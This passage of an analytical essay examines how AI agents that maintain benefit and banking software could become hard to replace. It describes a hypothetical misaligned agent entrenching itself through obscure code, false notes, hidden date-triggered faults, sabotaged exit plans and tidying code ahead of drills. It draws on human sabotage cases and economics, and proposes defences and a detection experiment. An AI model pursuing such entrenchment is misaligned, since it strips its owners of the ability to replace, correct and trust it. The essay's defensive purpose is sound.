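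This argument applies to agents' code as well as to COBOL. After ten years of correct payments, a benefit system written by agents would also contain rounding rules, exceptions and file layouts that other organisations relied on. Its owner could have a replacement written in days and still be afraid to switch to it.

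## What changes if the AI maintainer has aims of its own

COBOL programs stay in use because replacing them is expensive and risky, not because they resist replacement. An AI agent that maintains software decides how to write the code, what to record about it and how to answer questions about it. If the agent had an aim that it could pursue better by keeping the job, it could use those decisions to make itself hard to replace.

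In this section, an agent has an aim if its actions consistently push towards some result, regardless of what happens inside it. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

### How the argument works

Suppose the fictional benefit agency asks an agent to program the savings law, which requires payments in whole dollars. The agent could write one clearly labelled line that drops the cents. It could also spread the rule over three modules and a table of number codes, with terse notes that are easy for it to read but hard for others. Claimants would get the right amount either way, and the agent could explain the tangled version whenever staff asked, but another maintainer would need far longer to change it. After a few hundred such amendments, if a manager wanted to switch to a cheaper model, everyone would truthfully warn that switching was dangerous.

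Four things must hold for this to happen:

- **An aim served by staying.** The agent gets more of what it pursues if it remains the maintainer.
- **Influence over the code or its documents.** The agent can shape what its successor will have to work from.
- **Weak checks.** Nobody notices needless obscurity, or nobody has the time to object to it.
- **Continued delegation.** The owner keeps giving the agent work, so the obscurity accumulates.

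The first condition is the most doubtful. The usual argument for it is that an AI can achieve almost any long-term aim better if it keeps running and keeps its access, so AIs with very different aims could all have a reason to avoid replacement. The legal scholar Salib (2026) makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that an AI able to build a more capable version of itself would probably avoid doing so because the new version might not share its aims. An AI has this reason to hold back only if it can improve itself and recognise the danger of a misaligned successor before it can make a successor share its aims.

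Salib writes about self-improvement, but the reasoning also applies to maintenance. An agent has a reason to resist a handover if it expects the next model to have different aims, but not if it expects the next model to share its own. The reasoning also requires an aim that outlasts the task, because an agent that aims only to finish today's amendment gains nothing from being needed next year.

Training could produce similar behaviour even in a model that has no long-term plan and doesn't represent its own survival. If a developer rewarded its models when customers kept using them, training would favour code that customers can't do without as well as code they like.

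The other three conditions depend mostly on the owner, and an agent-only system already comes close to meeting them. At OpenAI, agents wrote the million-line product and did nearly all the reviewing. If an owner comes to depend on agents by accident, a misaligned agent therefore has little left to do. But the argument no longer holds if the owner removes any one of the conditions, and the owner can do that without finding out what aims a model has.

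Current agents sometimes act outside their instructions, for example by working around a restriction instead of stopping, but there is no documented case of an agent making code hard to maintain in order to stay in use. Investigators could miss this, because deliberately obscure code would look much like the messy code agents ordinarily produce. But owners can log every command an agent runs, which gives them more records to search than most employers have for a human programmer.

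### Losing control with nobody trying to take it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their institutions even if no AI sought power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them, for instance as workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over more of the work, these institutions depend on people less and have less incentive to look after them. Organisations that keep people in a role on principle lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to spread from one part of society to another. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend money to influence the government and public opinion.

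The same thing could happen on a small scale in the benefit agency, without anyone planning it and with agents that do only what the agency asks. The agents can program a new rule in an afternoon, so the legislature gets used to changing benefits with two weeks' notice. After a few years the agency can't go back to human programmers, because the laws now assume a speed that only agents can reach.

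A benefit office has no competitor that could drive it out of business, so the argument applies to it less directly than to a bank. This kind of drift should also be easier to reverse. If the agents follow instructions, the agency can ask them for a clear manual, pay staff to study it, and become less dependent on them. A misaligned agent might write a manual that leaves out what its successor would need most.

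Complicated code alone can't show whether an agent is careless or has a motive. The human projects in Orlanski and colleagues' comparison often grew more tangled too, so agents' habit of adding more code than a task needs doesn't settle the question. A developer could learn more from an experiment that gives one model the same amendment many times, telling it in half the runs that a rival model will take over next month and in the other half that it will keep the job. A rival would then make the next change in each version. Something other than carelessness would be at work if that change took three hours in one case and five in the other, but not if it took three hours in both. A capable model might recognise the experiment as a test, which would make the result less reliable.

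### People who made themselves hard to replace

From about 2014 to May 2016, David Tinley, a contract programmer for Siemens in Pennsylvania, got himself more work by hiding logic bombs (instructions that cause a fault under chosen conditions) in programs he had designed for the company. The programs malfunctioned after a certain date, and Siemens, which didn't know why, had Tinley fix them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the scheme came to light when he was away and staff had to open the files without him. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $7,500, and he had to pay $42,000 in restitution.

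Davis Lu, a software developer, wrote code that locked his colleagues out of the network when his employer disabled his account, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). He received four years in prison for malicious code that cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. The kill switch didn't protect his job because his employer didn't know about it. Similar sabotage would be more likely to keep an AI maintainer in place. If the system broke down whenever the agency tried another model, the agency might go back to the old one without the AI having to make a threat.

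Most people who become indispensable do nothing illegal. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) argues that managers spend their company's money on things that are worth more under them than under anyone else. Its examples include a secretary who arranges the computer files so that nobody else can work them out, and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish.

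Their main model concerns company bosses. Suppose a railway's chief executive can earn 20√*I* million dollars for the company by investing *I* million in track, and the best available replacement would earn 80% of that. The board lets the executive keep half of the difference as pay:

| | Best for the owners | With extra investment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100m | $144m |
| Earnings under the present executive | $200m | $240m |
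| Earnings under the replacement | $160m | $192m |
| Company's value after the investment | $100m | $96m |
| Executive's advantage over the replacement | $40m | $48m |
| Executive's pay | $20m | $24m |
| Left for the owners | $80m | $72m |

The extra $44 million of track earns only $40 million, but the executive invests in it anyway because it raises the executive's pay by $4 million. An executive who owned 1% of the shares would lose only $80,000 on them.

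Economists had mostly worried that people would invest too little in a relationship because they expected the other side to exploit them. Shleifer and Vishny's managers instead invest too much because the money isn't theirs, and an agent that writes code at its owner's expense is in the same position. Shleifer and Vishny argue that head offices give divisions tight budgets, even when money is plentiful, to limit entrenchment. An owner could likewise limit how much code an agent may add for a given change.

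The model works only if the spending is hard to undo. A specialised factory that would sell at a large loss protects a manager, but hiring workers doesn't, because a successor can fire them. Code used to be like the factory, but as AI makes rewriting it cheaper, it becomes a less effective way for anyone to entrench themselves. An owner still has to establish that the new code is correct.

### The economics of hold-up

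When one side of a deal has become dependent on the other, the other can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates it with a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two firms sign a long-term contract, but they can't foresee everything. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, which the contract doesn't mention and which costs the mine more to produce. The mine's owner can charge a high price for switching because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive.

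The plant's owner could avoid this by buying the mine, and with it the right to decide whatever the contract left open. Hart adds that the purchase would not be worth much if the mine's manager were indispensable, since the manager could then demand a huge pay rise for digging the right coal. The benefit agency is in that situation. It owns its code and can order any change, but that right is worth little if only one maintainer can carry out the order.

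Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes how an owner gets into this position. Many suppliers may compete for the first contract, but the winner learns things on the job that the others don't know, so few serious rivals are left at renewal. Williamson thinks most people keep their promises most of the time, and he expects trouble mainly when something unforeseen raises the stakes. By the same logic, years of good routine work from an agent would be limited evidence of how it would behave in a crisis like the one in 2020, when losing it would do the agency the most harm.

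Economists disagree about one part of this theory, whether gaps in contracts can explain who owns what. According to VoxEU, nearly all of Hart's recent work leaves aside his account of why firms own things because of a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. The claim that a dependent customer bargains from a weak position doesn't require that account to be right.

These human parallels only partly fit an AI maintainer. An agent doesn't negotiate a salary. Its developer sets the price, and the developer can exploit a customer as dependent as TSB was on Lloyds even if the model has no aims of its own. The agent itself could gain latitude, which Shleifer and Vishny also count among a manager's rewards. A government agency that can't do without an agent may leave it with more access than it needs, or overlook a breach for which it would have removed a replaceable agent.

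Another difference is that the secretary remembers how the files work, while an agent often starts a task with no memory beyond the files it receives. To keep a scheme going for years, the agent would have to write it down where others might find it, or each new session would have to arrive at it independently. Persistent notes that only the agent reads make entrenchment easier, so the owner has good reason to inspect them.

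Tinley also affected only one company. A model that acted as he did would do so everywhere it was used, which would increase the damage but make discovery more likely. If 50 agencies used the model and each had an independent 5% chance of noticing in a given year, the chance that at least one would notice is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That agency's discovery would warn all the others if the agency published it.

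### Could a rival model take over?

A sceptic can reply that the owner only has to use a different model to check the code. Tinley's employer had no second programmer who could read every file in an afternoon, but the benefit agency can rent a model that can. If models can now explain 50-year-old COBOL, they should also be able to understand code written by other models. An agent that tangles code on purpose also makes it harder for itself to read later, when it has no memory of writing it.

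This is a good reply, and it makes entrenchment through sheer obscurity look difficult. But reading the code is only part of the cost of switching. Suppose the agency faces these costs:

```
Rival model reads and tidies the code            $0.2m
Parallel running and checking of differences     $1.5m
Risk of a failed switch: 5% × $20m of damage     $1.0m
Total                                            $2.7m
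```

These figures are only illustrative, but checking also took much of the time in the bank and tax migrations. Even if the rival read the code for free, switching would still cost the agency $2.5 million, so the agency would tolerate up to that much in bad service or overcharging before leaving. A misaligned agent would therefore gain more by making the switch look risky than by making the code unreadable.

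A rival also has to work from the code and notes the first agent left behind. It can find out what the code does, but if the notes give a false reason for an exception, the rival will probably believe them. Programmers at least had reason to be careful with employer 4471 in the old benefit program because nothing explained it, whereas a convincing false explanation would give them no reason for caution. Hidden faults are also a danger, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a later date, as Tinley's did.

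The rival model may not be independent either. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train new models on the output of older ones, so two models could miss the same faults or even share an aim. If the rival is misaligned in its own way, the owner has changed maintainers without solving the problem. The sceptic's reply is strongest when the owner can choose among several good models from different developers and can check their work without relying on any of them.

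### Exit plans

For years, banks have had to think about how they would leave their suppliers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, requires financial firms to be able to end a contract for an important computer service without disrupting their business or harming their customers. It also requires them to identify alternatives and to have exit plans that are documented, "sufficiently tested" and regularly reviewed. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has had similar expectations since March 2022, covering both an orderly departure and an emergency, such as the supplier's collapse.

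Many of these exits would be hard to carry out. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, collected details of all their outsourcing for its *Outsourcing register* (2024). The 109 banks had 10,427 contracts with outside companies for critical functions, and about half of these supported work that could not wait. For 20% of the contracts, the banks said they could not bring the work back in-house, and for 5% they said no other supplier could do it. An agent-only system would belong with the 20%, so banks had accepted this sort of dependence on ordinary suppliers well before AI agents could maintain software.

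Those figures include only exits that banks called impossible. *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites an analysis in which about 82% of critical or important arrangements were "difficult or impossible" to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring in-house. The two analyses measured different things, but together they suggest that exits are usually hard but rarely impossible.

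Supervisors have found that it is easier for banks to have an exit plan than to test it. The ECB said in 2023 that plans had to be tested and fit for purpose, and that some banks had reported weaknesses. By the banks' own assessment, about 12% of contracts for critical functions broke European outsourcing guidelines, and the banks had not audited 60% of those in the previous three years. In November 2025 the ECB still listed problems with the continuity of computer systems among the deficiencies it had told banks to correct. Inspectors in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece have begun to look at how exit strategies work in practice, according to KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026*. KPMG sells advice on such inspections, so it benefits if banks expect them to be demanding. Published findings mostly concern the plans and include little about how real exits went.

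A tested plan would help against accidental dependence, because the test shows the owner what its staff no longer know. It helps less against a misaligned agent. Many AI models are available through more than one cloud company, so a bank could satisfy its supervisor with a plan to run the same model on another company's cloud. That would protect the bank if a supplier failed, but the same model would still maintain its systems. People or a different model also have to write the plan, since an agent that wanted to stay could write one that fails. None of these rules covers a state benefit office.

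### Escrow, specifications and tests

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Independent evidence on how well this works is hard to find. Escode, which sells escrow, says its own industry studies show that many firms lack tested exit plans for critical cloud software. That may be true, but it doesn't show that escrow fills the gap.

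Ordinary escrow secures access to code, so it doesn't address dependence on agents. The benefit agency already has all its code, as COBOL owners did, but lacks people who understand it. Depositing the AI model in escrow would be more useful in an outage, but developers guard their best models closely, and a released copy of a misaligned model would still be misaligned.

A different sort of deposit could help against deliberate entrenchment. The agency could store every past version of the code, the agents' instructions and their notes where no agent can alter them. If it later suspected a model, it could restore a version from before that model started work. The archive would also help with accidental dependence by preserving whatever reasons people gave the agents.

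Keeping its own specifications and tests would help the agency more. Independent checks were central to Carlini's compiler project, but benefit agencies have a poor record of keeping even their manuals up to date.

Good specifications reduce both kinds of dependence, because a rival model could use them to replace even a badly tangled program and check the result against the agency's own worked examples. Agents must not be able to edit those examples, and some of the examples should be hidden from them.

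These checks could still miss a deliberate fault. Tinley's programs worked until a certain date, so tests run before then would have passed. The agency can look for a date trigger by running its tests with the computer's clock set months or years ahead, as many organisations did before the year 2000. But an agent could choose a different trigger, such as a rare combination of employer and benefit. The agency would then have to search the code for conditions that no rule explains, a task suited to a second model.

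### A second maintainer

Hart's power plant could instead be built at an equal distance from several mines. It would pay more for transport every year, but no single mine could force it to accept worse terms. Williamson notes that a buyer can also have a product redesigned to suit more suppliers, though it will perform somewhat worse. The benefit agency could use common programming tools and plain documents so that other models can maintain its system, even where one model works faster with its own methods.

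The agency could also give a fifth of its changes to a model from another developer and have that model review the rest. Doing this work matters more than holding a contract, because a supplier that never works on the system learns nothing about it and will be little better prepared to help than one with no contract. Swapping the two models' roles every few months would prevent either from gaining the advantage that Williamson describes.

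Organisations have found it hard to keep a second supplier for older systems. IBM's customers have few other places to buy a mainframe, and half of what banks supervised by the ECB spend on outsourcing critical functions goes to 20 providers. Owners of agent-written systems are better off in this respect, because several developers now offer capable models and none of these models needs years to learn the code.

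If an owner has come to depend on one model by accident, a second model provides a backup when the first becomes unavailable, unless a government restricts both. It does not restore the staff's understanding of the system. A second model is also one of the better defences against deliberate entrenchment, because the first agent can no longer rely on being the only one that understands the system. The second model's value depends on how different it is from the first.

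### Practising without the usual maintainer

Siemens caught Tinley by chance, when its staff needed his files while he was away. If someone else had opened those files every few months as a drill, the scheme might have lasted weeks instead of two years. Rehearsals have also helped banks. Commonwealth Bank's move to the cloud went smoothly after several rehearsals, while TSB skipped a crucial test before its own migration.

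The agency would need two exercises. In one, staff make a real change without AI, which measures how far they depend on agents in general. In the other, they use only the second model, which measures how far they depend on the first. The agency can easily compare the results over time. If a change to the child allowance took the engineers two days last year and takes nine this year, the agency is losing control of the system, whatever the cause.

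If each engineer earns $150,000 a year, taking all five off their normal work for four weeks a year costs about $58,000 in salaries. That is little compared with the cost of a failed switch, but the four weeks have no visible benefit in a year without a crisis, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to cancel them. Few organisations are likely to keep setting the time aside unless a legislature or supervisor requires it.

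Drills counter accidental dependence because they give people practice as well as information. They can also expose a misaligned agent, but only if it can't prepare for them. If an agent knew which part of the system the staff would work on next month, it could tidy that part and leave the rest alone. So the agency would have to choose the task at random on the day of the drill and keep its plans for the drill out of the files its agents read.
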